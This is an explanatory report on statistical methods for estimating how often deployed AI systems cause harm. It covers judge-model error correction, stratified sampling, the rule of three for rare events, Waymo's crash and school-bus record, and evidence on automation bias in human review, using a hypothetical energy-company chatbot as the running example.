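Only 360 of the 2,356 flags, or 15 per cent, are correct. The raw rate is 1.18 per cent, nearly six times the true rate. The judge is accurate on both kinds of conversation, but harmless ones outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones produces 1,996 false alarms.

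Pinterest uses a judge model because it cuts the cost of labelling by more than 90 per cent. Dobi and colleagues compare the judge with the majority vote of three human labels and start publishing a figure only when the two are close enough. People then check a random part of each day's sample, and staff retest the judge on fresh examples with agreed labels. They also retest it after every model update, because models differ widely in how many violations they detect.

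### Correcting the judge's count

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can work back to the true rate. The conversations that the judge flags are the harmful ones that it catches and the harmless ones that it gets wrong:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate − (1 − specificity) = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

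Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the energy company, that is (0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00178 / 0.89 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

The correction recovers the true rate here because the assumed error rates are exactly right. If the company believed that the specificity was 98.9 per cent instead of 99, it would get 0.00078 / 0.889, or about 0.09 per cent, less than half the true rate. At 98.8 per cent, it would get an impossible result slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters much less. If the company assumed 80 per cent instead of 90, it would get 0.23 per cent. Dobi and colleagues also conclude that specificity matters more when violations are rare, so they tune their judge mainly to avoid false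 alarms. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The energy company's false-alarm rate is 85 per cent of its measured rate, so it could not publish the uncorrected rate.

To find out the judge's error rates, people have to label a calibration set, a collection of conversations that the judge has also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the uncertainty of those rates in the confidence interval. By its variance formula, a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations would give the energy company an interval from zero to about 0.9 per cent, which is wider than the interval from reading 1,000 random conversations without a judge. To know the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have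 to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

### When the judge helps

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge model gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough to improve on the human labels there, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

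Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's rate for all conversations and subtracts its average error in a random sample that people have labelled. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided that the labelled cases are a random sample. Their formulas give these approximate results for the energy company if staff label 1,000 random conversations:

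| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.14 |
| Judge with Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.32 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.13 |

The judge improves the estimate only in the tuned version, by about as much as reading another 160 conversations would. For the Rogan–Gladen estimate to match human labels alone, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 700, instead of one in 100. But if the fault occurred in 10 per cent of conversations, the same judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an interval about half as wide as the one from human labels alone. A judge's usefulness for measuring a rate therefore depends on both its accuracy and how common the harm is.

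Rogan–Gladen has one practical advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the share of harmful cases in the calibration set differs from the share in live use, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The company could therefore add known harmful conversations from its complaints files to the calibration set. However, customers noticed these cases, so the judge may detect them more easily than other harmful cases.

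The judge's error rates may also differ between versions of the assistant. Suppose a supplier's update changes the assistant's wording and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, while the true rate of harm stays at 0.2 per cent. If the company keeps using the old specificity, its corrected estimate of the harm rate rises to 0.31 per cent, and it may wrongly conclude that the update increased harm.

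Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in test questions on biology. He summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. One judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When he corrected both models' results using error rates from only one of them, the comparison confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. He recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting both results. The energy company's judge scores 0.89 by this measure, which is far better but still not enough for a precise correction when the harm is as rare as 0.2 per cent.

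### Reading where the harm is likely to be

Staff can use a judge to help choose which conversations to read, even if it is poor at measuring a rate. In stratified sampling, the company divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and reads a larger share of the conversations in groups that contain more harm. It then weights each conversation it has read by the number of conversations that one represents.

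Suppose staff read one in four of the flagged conversations, which is 589, and one in 40 of the unflagged ones, which is 4,941. On average they would find 90 harmful conversations in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample:

estimated total = (90 × 4) + (1 × 40) = 400

If the company forgot the weights and divided 91 by the 5,530 conversations that staff read, it would get 1.6 per cent, eight times the true rate. With the weights, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 300 to 500 harmful conversations, compared with about 170 to 630 from a simple random sample of the same size. The interval is approximate because the estimate of harm in the unflagged conversations is based on a single case.

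Staff have to read some unflagged conversations, even though nearly all of them are harmless, because the judge missed 40 of the 400 harmful ones. If an update caused another 400 harmful conversations of a kind that the judge didn't recognise, the true total would double, but staff who read only the flagged conversations would still find 360.

This reading would take about 460 hours, nearly three people's full-time work for a month. With a budget of 1,000 conversations, the most efficient split would be about 230 flagged and 770 unflagged. But in most months staff would find no harmful conversations among the 770, so they could estimate only an upper limit on how many the judge missed. They could use the time better by making a third group of unflagged conversations that come close to the judge's threshold or mention debt collectors, and reading more of those.

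Pinterest takes this idea further by giving each item its own chance of selection. The chance rises with the number of views and with a risk score from the site's safety models, and every item in the records has some chance. Staff then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. Dobi and colleagues report that samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In their simulations, a less accurate risk score widened the interval but did not bias the estimate. When selection relied too heavily on the score, a few items with very large weights dominated the result. The evidence comes from Pinterest's own staff, who keep the site's actual rates confidential, and it concerns posts, although the statistical method also applies to conversations.

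### Reporting uncertainty

A participant in a workshop Rao and colleagues held for NIST said people who monitor AI systems ignore measurement uncertainty. At a minimum, the energy company should publish the number of harmful cases, the number of conversations staff read, the interval, the sampling method, and the versions of the rule, the judge and the assistant. "Two of 1,000 random June conversations, 0.02 to 0.72 per cent" is more useful to a manager than "0.2 per cent".

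The usual interval formulas treat every chat as independent. If one customer has 12 chats about the same wrong bill, those chats provide less information than 12 chats with different people. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this. Software picks customers at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the rate from all the chats of the customers it picked. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

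*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method to compare reviews of scientific papers. A judge model decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. Because each paper produced many pairs, the analysis resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from a small calibration set, where the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The energy company could do the same, resampling customers instead of papers. The method still depends on the judge's error rates being the same for every kind of conversation.

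A rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. At Pinterest, short-term changes often come from labelling errors or a different mix of topics. When an alarm goes off, staff rerun the judge on the same sample and experts check the cases that most affect the total before anyone accepts that the rate has risen.

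### Two published estimates

Few AI companies have published rates from live use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder calculated that 0.07 per cent of about 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people, and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. The table's two columns are not always comparable. For suicide risk, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

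OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside experts review them, and used a detection system to find matching conversations. It explains that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. But it gives no sample size, confidence interval or error rate for the detector, and doesn't say whether it corrected the figures for detection errors. This matters because the reported rates are so low. If the detector wrongly flagged just 35 users in every 100,000, half of the 0.07 per cent would be false alarms. The same concern applies to the rarest risks in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations.

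OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They illustrate how a problem affecting a tiny share of users can involve a great many people, but they measure distress among users rather than how often ChatGPT harmed anyone.

Stamatis and colleagues ran a judge model four times on each of 20,000 Ash conversations from September and December 2025. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in 80 of these, and Ash had not given the user any crisis resources in three of the 80.

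To find out what the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labelled them. Six contained such a risk (1 per cent, with an interval of about 0.4 to 2.2 per cent). The judge had flagged all six, and five of the 594 others. Its measured sensitivity was therefore 100 per cent, but with only six cases the true figure could be as low as 54 per cent.

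These numbers allow a rough test of the Rogan–Gladen correction on real data. In December the judge flagged 2.24 per cent of conversations, and the correction lowers this to 1.4 per cent, reasonably close to the clinicians' 1 per cent. But the interval for the judge's specificity runs from 98.1 to 99.7 per cent, and using the low and high ends gives corrected rates of 0.35 and 1.9 per cent respectively. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, but the blinded review of random conversations is still the strongest part of the study because it doesn't depend on the judge to find the cases.

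### Privacy and its cost in accuracy

The company has to settle the conflict between monitoring and privacy separately for each part of the process.

Requiring consent affects who is in the sample. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats and business accounts. Suppose 60 per cent of the energy company's customers agree to let staff read their chats. If 0.1 per cent of their chats are harmful, compared with 0.35 per cent among customers who refuse, the overall rate is 0.2 per cent. A sample from those who agree would give an estimate of about 0.1 per cent, however many chats staff read. The company can at least compare the two groups using information it already has, such as customers' debt and age.

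Retention is how long the company keeps the text. If it deletes chats after 30 days, staff can't apply a revised rule to older ones, or check the advice that led a customer to complain three months later. Keeping only the labelled sample for longer exposes far fewer people than keeping every chat, and still allows comparisons over time.

Restricting access to a few trained staff protects customers but reduces the number of conversations the company can label. If staff can read only 500 a month and find one harmful conversation, the estimate is still 0.2 per cent, but the interval widens to between about 0.005 and 1.1 per cent.

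Redaction removes names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads a conversation. Staff need the account number to check whether a balance was correct, so the software should attach the correct balance before removing the number. If health details are removed, staff could miss the mention of a ventilator that makes an answer dangerous. Redaction also doesn't fully protect people's identities. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity may be enough to identify someone.

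In aggregate analysis, a model labels the conversations and people see only totals. To protect individuals, a company might hide any count below ten. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the 8,000 conversations with medically dependent customers would include 16 harmful ones. Across ten regions, that is an average of fewer than two per region, so the company would hide most or all of the regional figures and might not notice if one region had most of the cases.

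*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, proposes labelling only the AI's replies and testing the detector on artificial or outside conversations, so that staff don't routinely read customers' chats. This could work when the problem is visible in the reply itself, but it would work badly for "your supply will not be affected", which can be true for one street and dangerously wrong for another. The paper also warns that error rates from test data may not apply to live conversations. For the energy company, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity would be enough to halve its estimate.

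When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on a public collection of chats instead of OpenAI's private records, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The public chats dated from 2023 and 2024, so their age probably explains some of the difference. An outside researcher may accept the larger error because the private records aren't available. The energy company already has its own conversations and could let a small team read a random sample of them in full, while everyone else sees only the totals.

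## Judging harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that even a complete review finds none. Suppose staff at the energy company review all 200,000 conversations from one month, contact the customer in every worrying case, and find that no conversation led to a death or a serious injury. The company can rule out only the higher rates of harm, so it can't conclude that the assistant is safe.

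### The rule of three

Suppose that each conversation has the same small probability, p, of leading to severe harm, and that the conversations are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another. The probability that one conversation does no harm is 1 − p, and the probability that n conversations all do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

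(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If a harm has not occurred in n cases, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication, for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

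For the energy company, the bound is 3 / 200,000, or 1.5 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, there could be three severe harms a month, or 36 a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 conversations with no severe harm, which is six weeks' worth. If staff found one severe case, the company would need about 474,000 conversations.

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose the energy company looks for ten kinds of severe harm and finds none. Adding the ten separate bounds would give 30 cases a month, but the same data support a bound of three a month for all ten kinds combined.

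*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known about the risk. If the company had also examined a million clean conversations with the previous version of the model, it could count those too, and the bound would fall to 3 / 1,200,000, or one case every two months. But this assumes the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, which is what the company wants to find out after an update.

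### What weakens the bound

The bound of three a month also assumes that staff recognise every severe case. If they recognise only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s), so reviewers who miss half the cases can rule out only rates above six a month. This share is hard to estimate when there are few severe cases to test reviewers on, as with the six in the Ash study. If staff read a random 1,000 conversations instead of all 200,000 and find no severe cases, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent, or 600 cases a month.

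The rule requires independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. If each customer had ten conversations about the same problem, all with the same outcome, 200,000 conversations would provide only as much evidence as 20,000 independent ones, and the bound would be ten times higher, at 15 per 100,000.

Severe harm may also be possible only in unusual conditions. Suppose that people get hurt only when a storm cuts off a district and overloads the assistant. The number of storms then matters more than the number of conversations, and a summer without storms would provide no evidence about this risk. After 12 storms without an injury, the probability of an injury in the next one could still be as high as 22 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/12), since 12 is too few for the rule of three).

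### How far a self-driving car must drive

In the classic statement of the problem, the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

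Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires about 96 deaths ((1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96), because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the count. At the human death rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety would require hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public used the cars.

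Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, which are more common than deaths, since 100 cars could drive the necessary 1 million miles in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. His argument works only if driverless cars' crashes are no more likely to kill someone than human drivers' crashes.

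### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now publishes the kind of figures this debate lacked. It counts crashes per million driverless miles, regardless of fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside its car. It then compares the rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

The last column of the table gives the newest peer-reviewed results, from Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *Do time of day and day of week matter*, which covers 127 million miles up to September 2025. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the paper, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The other columns come from Waymo's public data page, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

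| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Reduction in the peer-reviewed study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% (77–88%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 86% (80–93%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 90% (78–100%) |

The 95 per cent reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if chance kept the count low, the long-run average over the same distance would probably be no more than about nine. Waymo can draw a conclusion from so few crashes because the difference is so large. It would need far more driving to show that its cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers.

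Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the rule-of-three calculation, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant result. The serious-injury figures are good evidence that its cars have hurt fewer people, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone.

### The human baseline

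The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Scanlon and colleagues found that people crashed much more often between midnight and 4 a.m., and that Waymo's cars drove disproportionately at risky times and in risky places. People driving at the same mix of times and places would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would fall to between 69 and 75 per cent if Waymo's cars were compared with the unadjusted human average.

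Many people don't report their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction on its data page would be about 74 per cent. The 32 per cent figure is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

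Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, objects in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study on Waymo's data page, by Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses the objection about cars. Over 25 million miles, it found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The mix of drivers is harder to correct for. Koopman would prefer to compare Waymo with a "careful and competent" driver, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The average driver is a reasonable baseline for asking whether replacing today's drivers reduces harm, but too low a standard for what a machine ought to achieve.

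Koopman also objects that such calculations assume software updates never add defects. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, so a dangerous new version could take some time to affect the total.

Waymo's researchers did much of this analysis themselves. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the figures but concedes that outside evaluators would be more credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since provided a check with *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions in federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

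The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's page reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where it drives. The independent study therefore supports Waymo's finding of a reduction better than it supports the exact size of that reduction.

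The energy company could use its telephone advisers as a baseline and have staff apply the same labelling rule to recorded calls. It would have to allow for differences in the mix of queries. Suppose the assistant and the advisers both make harmful mistakes in 0.1 per cent of simple queries and 1 per cent of difficult ones. If 10 per cent of the assistant's queries and 50 per cent of the advisers' are difficult, the assistant's overall rate is 0.19 per cent and the advisers' is 0.55 per cent. The assistant would look almost three times as safe, although it is no better at either kind of query.

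### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. By 24 November, when NHTSA wrote to Waymo, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five came after Waymo had written to reassure the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

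Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled these situations better than people did. It declined the district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school. In December it filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo also cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries in its announcement.

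The violations continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin total was 24 by mid-January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The account is preliminary, but it suggests that fixing the original software fault would not have prevented this violation, since the car did stop and the wrong answer came from a person.

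Nobody crashed on 12 January, so the incident does not appear in a crash rate. Even a collision with a child would only have raised Waymo's total of injury crashes from about 183 to 184, and the reduction would still have been 82 per cent. The evidence came mostly from cameras on the buses, which are separate from Waymo's crash reports.

A Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus on 12 January. To compare Waymo with human drivers, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each encountered, as well as how many violations each committed. Counting encounters would also help to test a fix. If Waymo's cars stopped correctly for all 50 buses in a trial, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 correct stops in a row.

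### What can stand in for counts

When a severe harm is too rare to count, a company can measure something related that happens more often. Each substitute depends on an assumption that the company should check.

Near misses, such as the passed school buses, are useful if a fairly constant share of them end in harm. Waymo's figures show that this share can change. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would mean about ten serious ones, but there were only three. An estimate like this can also be too low. Suppose an update halves the number of wrong answers the energy company's assistant gives about power cuts, but makes the remaining ones more convincing, so fewer customers charge their backup batteries. Near misses would fall, but serious injuries might rise.

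A company can also measure how often each safeguard fails and multiply the results. Suppose that each year the assistant wrongly tells 60 households with medical equipment that a power cut will miss them. The company also texts every household on its medical register, and 2 per cent of the texts don't arrive. If 5 per cent of backup batteries are flat, the expected number of households left without power is:

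60 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.06 a year, or one every 17 years

This estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose half of the 60 wrong answers go to households that never get a text because they are missing from the register. Those 30 households alone would produce 1.5 cases a year (30 × 0.05), about 25 times the first estimate. The company should therefore track the leading indicators for each safeguard and also check whether one fault can disable several safeguards at once.

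Targeted tests deliberately create dangerous situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for, and they estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations. Such tests can reveal a bad system without endangering the public, but they can be used to estimate a real crash rate only if the test situations match those on the road and occur in the same proportions.

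If the energy company tested the system with 3,000 questions about power cuts and medical equipment and got no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would be 0.1 per cent. At 500 such conversations a month, that is at most one dangerous answer every two months. Reading one month of real conversations and finding no dangerous answers would only give a bound of three a month. But if the 3,000 questions were rewordings of 30 originals, they could amount to little more than 30 independent trials, and the bound would be nearer 10 per cent.

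Companies can also pool their incidents if their systems are similar and they define incidents and measure use in the same way. American robotaxi companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for the others (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it counted incidents from several jurisdictions and miles only from California. It also counted near misses and software anomalies, so its rate isn't comparable with rates of police-reported crashes.

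Ten energy companies with 200,000 clean conversations each could together show that their average harm rate is below 0.15 per 100,000 conversations. One of them might still have a much higher rate because of its own instructions or customers. If they all used the same supplier's model, a single bad update could also affect all ten on the same day, and the 2 million clean conversations from before the update would not rule that out.

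## Testing whether human review catches errors

For many AI systems, the main safeguard is a person who approves the output before anyone acts on it. Staff at the energy company approve each of the assistant's 10,000 monthly draft replies to complaints. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74 per cent of the respondents who described their checks relied on people. But people make mistakes, like the remote worker who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. The company can measure how often its staff approve a faulty draft, just as it can measure the share of its text messages that don't arrive.

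### What reviewers need

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially supervises a system but can't exercise independent judgement in practice. Reviewers may lack time, expertise, evidence or the authority to change anything. For example, a reviewer at the energy company who sees the draft reply but not the customer's bills can't tell whether the refund in it is correct.

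Reviewers can miss errors when they have too little time, even when no AI is involved. In American debt cases, a court can rule for the creditor by default if the debtor doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend four minutes checking each request for default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. For the study, law students audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, taking an average of 14 minutes per case. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

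Reviewers also can't catch errors in outputs they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the energy company let the assistant send "simple" replies without approval, it would have to measure the errors in those replies separately.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the work of Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who attributed this bias to how people allocate their attention. A run of sound drafts can make a reviewer less careful. Missed errors add to the effect, because the reviewer remembers the drafts containing them as sound too.

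*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that run of good advice contributed to the later errors.

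Distrusting all advice would not solve the problem, because reviewers would then reject good advice as well. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It takes two rates to measure this, each limited to cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

reliance on the AI = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

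self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first rate and zero on the second. Ideally both would be 100 per cent.

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But a company can appoint a reviewer without knowing how many errors that person catches.

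### What happens when the advice is wrong

The experiment closest to the energy company's situation comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90 per cent of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The simulation was small, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere, but it shows that reviewers' confidence in the drafts is poor evidence that their review works.

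People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given error-free recommendations.

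The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that it can be. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below their unaided level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether citing sources helps. In their study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so on average the system clearly helped. Its effect on the doctors' reliance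 depended on how the sources looked to them:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when the sources seemed to support it. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, a draft reply that quotes a real company rule but misapplies it could mislead the energy company's reviewers in the same way.

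The denominator matters here too. The 23 harmful changes were only 3 per cent of the 736 decisions, but when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the right answer 35 per cent of the time (17 of 48). Some other studies publish only harmful changes as a share of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6 per cent of observations. Both denominators include cases where the AI was right. The 0.6 per cent is good evidence that the tool did little harm in that trial, but it doesn't measure how often pathologists accepted wrong advice.

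Most of these experiments were in medicine, and the material under review contained many errors. Three of six recommendations were wrong in the Pakistani trial and four of 18 drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, compared with one in 20 at the energy company. Reviewers may be less alert when errors are rarer, so the experiments may overstate how well human review works.

There is less evidence from business. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) ran an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed for fairness. This may be partly because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, which a reviewer looking at one application can't easily see.

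### When people and AI do better together

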